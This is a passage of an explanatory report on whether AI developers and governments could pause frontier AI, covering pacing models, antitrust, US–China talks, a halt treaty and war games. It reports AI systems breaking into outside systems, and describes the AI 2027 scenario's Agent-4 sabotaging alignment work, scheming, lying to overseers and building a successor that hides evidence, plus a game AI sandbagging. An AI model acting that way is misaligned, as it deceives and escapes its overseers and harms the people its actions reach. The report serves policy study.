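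Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggested that the Democratic majority elected in November might be more willing to pass an AI law, but noted that Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass expire in early January, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

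Amodei wrote in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation moves very slowly while AI advances "at a lightning pace." In the earlier example, a developer would finish three more generations in the first year that Congress debated a waiting period.

### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, propose a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040, as reported in Axios' *First look*. They don't think people can prevent it forever. They want several companies in several countries to approach it slowly, over perhaps a decade, under a verified deal between the major powers. This would give governments time to prepare for job losses and keep any one company or country from gaining too much power.

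A waiting period on its own would fall far short of that goal. If superintelligence is six generations away and each generation takes 120 days, it would arrive in about two years. A 75-day wait before each generation would add at most 450 days. Delaying superintelligence until 2040 would require waits of about 22 months each, which would give developers a strong incentive to find ways around the rule.

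The plan therefore relies heavily on openness. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. This would make cheating harder, but it would also show trailing developers how the leaders build their models. That is a serious drawback for a government that wants to keep its country ahead, but closer to an advantage for the AI Futures Project, whose researchers want power spread more widely.

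According to Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*, OpenAI's leaders objected in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. But in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they suggested slowing it with a yearly limit on how fast frontier capabilities could grow, and thought that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" towards making oversight workable.

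The amount of surveillance a rule needs depends on what it stops. To enforce a limit on giant training runs, inspectors would have to watch a fairly small number of data centres. The waiting period would require more access inside each company, because evaluators would need records of which models the staff had used and for what. A permanent ban would need the widest surveillance, since better methods may eventually let people train dangerous models on far fewer chips. Kokotajlo concedes that his audience may not listen, but thinks it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good."

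### A board with powers from Congress

The US government might also take over AGI development and run it as a single project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how such a project could stop if it became too dangerous, without recommending that the government start one. Her proposals include a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress.

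The project's technical staff would have to make a safety case to the board, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. They would do this before and after pre-training, before internal use, and before giving the model any more access or computing power. The board could let them continue only by a supermajority vote, so a minority of its members could stop the project.

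In an emergency, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once through a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say on when to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt.

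Someone might abuse the staff's power to halt work in order to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this risk, but thinks that requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour would limit the damage. A more cautious version would let staff only request a halt, and auditors would have to review the request quickly. This version would fail if the danger developed faster than the review.

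She also wants an emergency reporting system modelled on the one that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, that system cut the average time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar system might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the early warning signs of the Hugging Face attack in time.

Unlike a private company, the project could set one standard for pausing without worrying that a less careful American competitor would overtake it. But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If the board applied its standard honestly, it would probably have to stop the project, possibly for a long time. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

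The government would probably have started the project in order to reach AGI before its adversaries, so the board would face great pressure to accept weaker evidence. Congress could help the board resist some of that pressure by writing the standard of proof into law and giving members fixed terms. A president who could dismiss members at will might replace enough of them to reverse a vote to stop.

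## Can rivals stop together?

A board empowered by Congress could halt an American project but not a Chinese one, and a company's directors can't stop even a competitor in the same city. Since nobody has authority over all the rivals, they will stop together only if each would rather keep the arrangement than break it.

### Two companies at a shared pace

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down together without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can see the other's progress and change its own speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed), whereas each side in the one-shot race models chooses only once.

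Meanwhile safety, meaning alignment research and society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster cannot happen while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster could happen at any moment, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

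Pacing means that both firms advance at speed g, level with safety. If both race instead, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they have to live with the danger. Fudenberg and Koh convert that danger into a single number, the effective hazard λ. It is the constant risk that would cost a racing firm as much as the actual, changing risk does. Their main condition for a lasting shared pace is

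λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Two selfish firms can keep to a set pace when, for them, the added danger of racing outweighs the added growth. Each holds back because it expects that if it races, the other will too, putting both in more danger. Faster safety research makes this easier because firms that keep to the pace then give up less growth.

But racing can also sustain itself. If a rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down loses growth and also falls behind, so it will race too unless λ is above (1 − g)α. When λ is between the two limits, the same firms facing the same danger could end up either racing or slowing down together.

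In one of the paper's numerical cases, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. One firm is slightly ahead and exactly level with safety. The table gives the total value of that firm's future profits as a multiple of its current profit rate. Fudenberg and Koh give the table's first two values, and the third follows from their formulas.

| What the leader does | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
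|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Races | 0.345 |
| Paces until the rival catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.340 |
| Paces throughout | Catches up, then paces | 0.370 |

The leader gains about 7% from slowing down if its rival also slows down, and loses about 1.5% if the rival doesn't. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will do the same.

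Before the two can pause together, the leader has to let its rival catch up, so it risks more than it first appears to. A company might accept that, but a government that wants to keep its country's lead over China would find it much harder. Pausing also doesn't reduce the danger from existing AI systems. If capabilities are already far above what safety research can handle, the firms face a long and risky wait without growth, and in the model they do better to keep racing.

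### Cheating in private

A developer can hide its progress by not releasing its models. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. The rival learns about the model only when it is deployed, which is also when the profits and the danger start. A firm that secretly goes at full speed builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone notices. Its rival can then go at full speed too, but it never closes the gap because both are moving at the same pace.

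The effect is easiest to see if the risk is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is above safety, with the other numbers as before. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety each get 0.400 from pacing forever. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival sees it at once, 0.377 with a lag of 0.25 and 0.410 with a lag of 1. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61, and at longer lags the firms no longer keep a shared pace. The units of time are arbitrary, so these lags can't be converted into months.

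Developers keep models in-house for months. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 out of caution, and a company breaking a deal could hide a prohibited model for just as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay in detecting such a model by tracking internal progress.

The model leaves out things that would make cooperation harder. It has two firms, while the real race has at least five American developers and dozens of Chinese ones. Both firms know how dangerous racing is, whereas a real developer might sincerely believe that its rivals are exaggerating the danger. But the model's firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they gave any weight to the harm to everyone else, they would pace more readily.

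### A pause that starts with a failed test

Pacing needs constant adjustment. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a simpler scheme that leaves developers alone until somebody finds a danger. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with any similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models it has already released and holds back related research.
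3. The developer or an auditor warns the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, or the developers could formally agree to it. They could all hire the same auditor and promise in their contracts to pause if any of them failed the auditor's tests. In the strictest version, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

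In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing on what is "sufficiently dangerous" is harder, and the scheme doesn't define that or what counts as a "similar" model. If Anthropic's model failed a test, OpenAI would have an interest in concluding that its own model was different.

Developers would also have less reason to test thoroughly, since a company that found a failure would have to stop. If its competitors had to stop too, they might press it to test less. An independent auditor would help with this, but a scheme that waits for a failed test could still trigger a stop too late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training after real break-ins, which their tests had not predicted.

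Open-weight models are another problem because developers can't recall them once they are released. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted participants not to publish the weights of frontier models at all. Many Chinese developers publish theirs, so they would have to change how they do business before joining.

### Why an agreement to pause might be illegal

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to compete less. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can face heavy fines, executives can go to prison, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses. If five developers read about the same danger and each decides alone to pause, they have probably broken no law, but if they promise one another to pause, they have agreed to hold back products that their customers want.

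Developers that agree to stop for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In the 1970s, a professional society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 because competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who claimed that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

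Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to slow a technology, because such an agreement can harm the public as easily as protect it. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would have reduced air pollution. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Leading AI companies might welcome a pause that also kept newcomers from catching up.

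Alaga and Schuett concluded that the need to avoid antitrust violations was one of the main obstacles to their scheme. They thought a third party could reduce the difficulty by passing on warnings, so rivals didn't have to deal with each other directly. A third party would help less if the companies had agreed in advance to stop when warned.

Governments could give companies firmer protection. Congress could exempt safety pauses from antitrust law, or require them, in which case companies would be obeying a law rather than a private agreement. A president could approve a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, if that part of the act is in force. The Justice Department can also review a plan and announce that it doesn't intend to sue, which is quicker but doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Companies can already lobby together for a law, since American courts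 generally protect joint appeals to the government.

The White House has already brought the main rivals together. In early December 2026, Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reported that the six companies in the White House accord had agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They also set deadlines for carrying out the accord, including an end-of-January deadline for minimum standards. The companies can discuss a joint pause at the forum, but they haven't promised one. Encouragement from officials also doesn't by itself protect companies from antitrust suits.

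### "We will if they will"

Many employees of frontier AI companies want their companies to be able to slow down together. By mid-September, 1,386 of them had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. By Fudenberg and Koh's account, it asked the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would require, but it didn't call for an immediate stop.

The letter is some evidence about whether staff would accept a halt. OpenAI's employees overturned their board's decision in 2023, partly because they could continue their work elsewhere. A joint pause would leave employees fewer places to go, and the letter's signers at least want such a pause to be possible. But people who sign an open letter may not be typical of their colleagues, and supporting research into pacing is much easier than accepting a long halt that reduces the value of their shares.

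Anthropic's position in June 2026 was also conditional, in that the company was open to a pause that other developers would join. This is more than a refusal, but a promise to stop if others stop doesn't require a developer to do anything until they do. A developer that expects its rivals to continue can make the promise sincerely and keep training for years. If every developer makes it, they can all end up waiting for someone else to stop first.

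If all the rivals do stop, each has to decide whether to believe the others. In 1958, the United States could detect Soviet nuclear tests, so Eisenhower knew within days that the Soviet Union had not met his condition. Outsiders did not learn that OpenAI's September pause had ended until the company told them three weeks later.

Even an imperfect inspection can make a rival's promise to stop much more credible. A developer might think there is an 80% chance that its rival has stopped. If an inspector who would catch nine in ten secret training runs finds nothing, the developer's confidence should rise to about 98%. If the inspector would catch only half of them and finds nothing, it should rise to about 89%.

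A promise to stop has some value even without an inspector. A company running a secret project would need many people to keep quiet, and it would risk a legal case for deception if it had told the public it had stopped. But these risks deter a company only if it expects someone to find out before it has benefited from the new model.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China began talking about AI during trade negotiations. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and kept US chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

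Later that week, after a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping's governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both statements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House used "super intelligence," while China kept "AI." Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying it "respects the US side's wording." Neither government agreed to slow or limit its AI work.

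A warning channel could still prevent a different disaster, in which one country retaliates for an accident. If an American company's agents broke out of a test and disabled a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A prompt explanation could reach them before they retaliated.

The American government could send that message only if it knew about the accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on what was serious enough to pass on. He suggested that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted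 that neither side had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would help them prepare for a joint pause, because they would struggle to agree on when to stop if they measured the danger differently.

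Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the following day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. The Czech article adds that Xi and President Biden made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

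TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance with the new understanding. Compliance would be very hard to check, since a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is technically involved. No separate session of the AI dialogue is publicly known to have taken place in November.

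In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). By that standard, he might accept shared tests or reporting rules, but a halt to frontier training would almost certainly cost too much.

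The United States also tightened its chip controls in the same weeks, to stop Chinese organisations from renting advanced processors in other countries. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could produce. He argued that China has little reason to accept limits because it is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

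### A treaty to halt the race

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, have drafted the kind of agreement that would stop the race (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of more dangerous AI until it can continue safely. People would still be able to use today's safe applications.

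The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes a model poses a systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier developers. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could go ahead under supervision. The draft sets a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models, since that can also make them more capable.

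Members would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could check what it was doing. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group small enough to escape the rule could not easily break the ban, but it could reach 10^22 operations in about eighteen days. Very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, which would help inspectors track new chips from the factory.

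The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The ban is necessary because a better training method could produce a dangerous model with far less computing power. Research is much harder to police than chips, which inspectors can count. To find out about ideas that researchers don't publish, inspectors would have to rely partly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

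An international technical body, supervised by member governments, would run the inspections and revise the limits as methods improved. Members could pressure a country that refused to join and, as a last resort, disable its AI facilities. The coalition could therefore act against a racer outside its borders, which no national regulator can do, but this could also start a war if the country had nuclear weapons.

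Scher and colleagues designed the treaty with the failures of the Biological Weapons Convention in mind. That convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Large data centres use enormous amounts of electricity, so they are much easier to find than a laboratory growing anthrax. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when they wrote it, but admitted that the political will did not exist.

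Their plan has probably become harder to carry out since then, because AI models now do a growing share of AI research. Even under a ban on large training runs, a cheating government could use the most capable existing models to find more efficient methods. The plan would therefore depend more on its limits on research, which are the hardest part to verify.

### Peace through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain the race without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argued that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage if it could prevent this, so a state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage the project. If every state expects sabotage, none should make such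 a bid.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading powers already deter each other from seeking AI dominance because each can sabotage the other's projects. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying on its rival's project and then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. To keep these attacks from leading to a wider war, the paper recommends that governments make clear in advance what they would attack and why, and build large data centres away from cities.

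The threat of sabotage might slow the race without requiring rivals to trust each other's promises. Fudenberg and Koh rely on a milder punishment, in which a firm that catches its rival cheating starts racing too. This response leaves the cheater with its lead, which sabotage can take away.

Deterrence works only if a state thinks its rival would probably notice a secret bid for dominance and succeed in sabotaging it. Suppose a government values dominance at 1 and the loss of its best data centres at −0.5. A secret bid is then worth trying unless the chance of sabotage is above two in three. If the government values dominance at 10 instead, the chance has to be above 95% to deter it.

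Detection is the most serious difficulty. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that a rival's progress may be very hard to judge from outside. A satellite can show a new data centre but not a better algorithm. A government may miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless project.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and everyone can recognise an attack. With AI, a state would have to strike first, against a company on its rival's soil that had attacked nobody, because of what the company's software might do in a few months. Leaders might hesitate, and a rival that expected this might risk continuing. Recursive self-improvement would make the decision even harder, because there is no obvious moment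 when it becomes a bid for dominance.

Deterrence and a negotiated halt could support each other. If both sides feared sabotage, they would have a good reason to accept inspections, because inspectors could persuade a nervous rival not to attack. A treaty would also be more credible if members could use force to stop one that cheated.

### Would a Western halt hand the lead to China?

The usual objection to any halt is that China would carry on. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. If every American developer stopped for a year and Chinese developers kept their current pace, China would be about five months ahead when the Americans started again. People who think whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world can't accept that risk.

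Bessent adds that the lead protects Americans now. Frudd quotes his claim that any attack using AI comes from "the Chinese models," and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The claim about attacks is wrong for 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations. The argument about defence is more reasonable, because if Chinese open-weight models give attackers new abilities, American companies will need good models to find and fix the flaws first. But they could use their existing models for this during a pause in training.

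The calculation about the seven-month lead also assumes that Chinese developers could keep up their pace without new American models to distil. Without those models, they would probably take longer than seven months to catch up. This reply works well for a pause of a few months but less well for a halt of several years, which would give China time to build more chips and make its own discoveries.

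Amodei answers the objection by supporting chip controls as well as pacing. The controls are supposed to preserve a lead that gives American companies time to work on safety. That makes sense for a short delay, but each new restriction also gives Chinese leaders more reason to think that American talk of safety is meant to keep their country behind.

The objection that China would continue if the United States stopped is weakest against an agreement that China joins, because the question then is whether anyone could catch China cheating. Someone who believes China would break any agreement may be right to demand strong inspections. Refusing to negotiate is harder to justify, since talks would reveal something about what China would accept and wouldn't require the United States to stop first.

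### The view from China

Chinese leaders usually discuss AI in terms of who will be allowed to benefit from it. In July 2026, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country," according to The Daily Jagran. He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and urged countries to use open-source AI. From this point of view, the United States is trying to make its early lead permanent, and its chip controls are part of the danger. A halt that began while American companies were ahead could look like another attempt to preserve that lead.

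Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, argued in Time in 2025 that the Chinese government treats safety as a condition for moving fast, and that Americans use China's supposed indifference to the risks as an excuse for their own haste. He cited Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, the inclusion of AI in China's national emergency plan, and the removal of thousands of products that broke the country's rules.

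This is good evidence that Beijing is willing to regulate its companies, but weaker evidence that it would hold back frontier research, since most of its enforcement has concerned content and public services. Ding's comparison to brakes supports having safety controls, but confidence in those controls may also lead developers to move faster.

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and several other Chinese scientists joined Western researchers in calling for international limits on AI, including a ban on systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help. These scientists have access to officials but don't speak for the government. In Shenzhen, Xi himself told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control," according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*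 (2026).

China might prefer a shared limit on the size of training runs to a slowdown by the United States alone. The United States would stay ahead under its own slowdown, while a limit of 10^24 operations on any training run would make its advantage in computing power nearly useless for training. Chinese leaders could present the limit as equal treatment, but losing that advantage would give American officials who want to stay ahead a reason to reject it.

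## What would leaders do in a crisis that has not yet come?

No board or government has yet had to decide whether to stop while believing that its next AI model could bring either dominance or disaster. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb came fairly close, but he didn't have to worry that the weapon would escape its owner's control. Without a real case to study, researchers have tried to learn what leaders would do from written scenarios and from games in which people play leaders in an invented crisis.

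### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a war game about the AI race. Usually four teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The teams invest in research, choose policies and bargain with one another, and facilitators work out the results. A game takes four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, a Wichita State University professor who helped create Intelligence Rising, said his team had spent a long time trying to shorten it, "and it just doesn't work."

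In 2024, Gruetzemacher and his colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played over four years. They found that AI races made the imagined worlds less stable, and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was very important because a lead is much less useful if a rival can steal it. An unexpected crisis could also completely change the course of a game.

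These games are useful evidence that people who start as rivals can negotiate a deal, which they would have no reason to keep if the race were a simple prisoner's dilemma. But they are a poor guide to how often real leaders would do the same, because the lessons come from facilitators' experience, which is better for spotting patterns than for measuring how often players race. Players can also negotiate face to face for an afternoon, without voters or shareholders to answer to.

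### Crisis meetings at RAND

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the president's most senior security advisers, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarised six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for support.

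Players' recommendations depended on which danger they took more seriously. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

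These judgments about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the winner gains are much the same as those that determine the outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model. People in a simulated crisis reasoned this way, which is encouraging for the theory. But a player who already wanted to race may have played down the danger to justify racing. The scenario also opens with news of a Chinese crash programme, which makes racing seem natural.

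*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another RAND scenario, in which a huge cyberattack hits the United States. The players did not learn until the second half that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Before then, they favoured completely different responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that once the agents had spread that far, an effective response might be almost impossible.

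Leaders who can't identify the cause of a disaster can't know whether stopping their own AI work would help. OpenAI already faced this problem in July 2026, when it took about a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

The best-known fictional decision comes from *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Its leading American developer, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human. By September 2027, the company is making a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. At OpenBrain's speed, that lead amounts to more than eight years of ordinary progress, which explains why nobody wants to give it up.

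OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them:

- Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it. This suggests that it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work.
- Probes that monitor its internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. But the probes also give false alarms.
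- Experiments with deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's training methods might fail to remove or even detect this kind of scheming. They don't show that Agent-4 is scheming.

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, researchers at OpenBrain want to shelve Agent-4, the company's newest model, and go back to an older one. The company's leaders are interested but won't act on circumstantial evidence while DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is so close behind. In October, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, setting off a public outcry. The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee has authority over the company's internal use of the model, which few real institutions outside a company have.

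The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would end America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or quickly negotiated a treaty. The chief executive suggests more safety training and monitoring, which would let the company continue at nearly full speed.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it. The successor then keeps the committee from seeing any evidence that would lead it to stop. China, now three months behind, offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the president turns them down because the United States is winning. The story ends in human extinction.

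In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It then brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. On that evidence, the company shuts Agent-4 down. It builds a more transparent model that speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and loses its lead. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Humans survive, but a small group ends up with enormous power. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox describe the two outcomes as extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power."

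The evidence is the same in both votes, and the outcome changes if only two members change their minds. This narrow margin doesn't mean that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the two outcomes were equally likely. They wrote the racing ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the vote and wrote a second ending by working out what would be most likely to keep humans in control. They thought slowing down was the better choice, but didn't recommend everything that followed from it.

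The slowdown ending is useful mainly for showing what a late halt would need. Someone has to leak the warning, the committee needs authority over internal use, and the company needs an older model it can trust and a lead large enough to allow a delay. The lack of any one of these could prevent the halt. Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it might find out about the committee's decision and act before anyone could carry it out. One of the scenario's creators acknowledged this difficulty when a reader raised it.

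The halt would also be harder if OpenBrain had close American competitors. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives it two, each only a month behind, because by the start of 2026 no single company seemed to be pulling away. A committee that oversaw only OpenBrain couldn't stop either competitor.

### Playing out the scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues also ran tabletop exercises while they were writing *AI 2027*, and people have continued to play versions of it. No systematic count of how these games ended appears to be public. The published accounts are mostly anecdotes from players:

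- In one game, all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to build superintelligence because they didn't expect to be able to control it.
- In another, the Western AI was on its users' side but openly held back its abilities. The human players didn't know its real aims and were horrified. The person playing it later explained that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.
- One player thought the Chinese team in a recent game had been too timid, and wanted to see whether it could do better by pushing for an early deal.

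We can't judge from the anecdotes how likely a halt is, but the second shows a difficulty leaders could face. An AI that refuses to help with dangerous research may look just like one that is hiding something, so leaders could mistake a reassuring sign for an alarming one. In *AI 2027*, the opposite mistake leads to the destruction of humanity.

### Would Alphabet's board stop?

A more optimistic argument appeared on an AI safety forum in 2024 as unfinished research. According to this argument, the leaders of a frontier developer would leave the race, whatever their rivals did, if they were all nearly certain that their next model would destroy humanity.

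In the post's hypothetical example, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tells Alphabet's board that his team is about to train a model that could win the race, and that OpenAI will get there first if they wait. His engineers think there is a 50% chance that the model will escape. If it does, there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct within five years. So if the board continues, it has a 50% chance of winning, a 25% chance of a major catastrophe and a 25% chance of extinction. The post predicts that the directors would stop, since they would probably not want to risk killing everyone, including themselves.

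It considers three reasons they might continue: they don't mind human extinction, they are extraordinarily willing to take risks, or they convince themselves that everything will be fine. It judges all three unlikely. But a director could have a better reason to continue, because stopping might not make anyone safer. If OpenAI is about to train an equally dangerous model, Alphabet's withdrawal would mostly change which company's model causes the disaster.

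A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a director values a safe win by Alphabet at 1, a safe win by OpenAI at 0.5 and extinction at −20. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the smaller catastrophes and assumes that Alphabet will win if it continues and OpenAI will win if it doesn't. The table gives the director's expected payoffs.

| Director's estimate of the extinction risk from Alphabet's model | Continue | Stop, if OpenAI's model is half as risky | Stop, if OpenAI's model is equally risky |
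|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.25 | −2.06 | −4.63 |
| 10% | −1.10 | −0.53 | −1.55 |
| 2% | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

If stopping halves the danger, a director who puts the risk at 25% or 10% should vote to stop, but one who puts it at 2% should continue. If stopping doesn't reduce the danger, all three directors should continue. So should a director who puts the risk close to 100%, though continuing would then be only slightly better than stopping, and the director might well refuse to take part on moral grounds. The forum argument therefore holds only if rivals are safer or would use the extra time to become safer.

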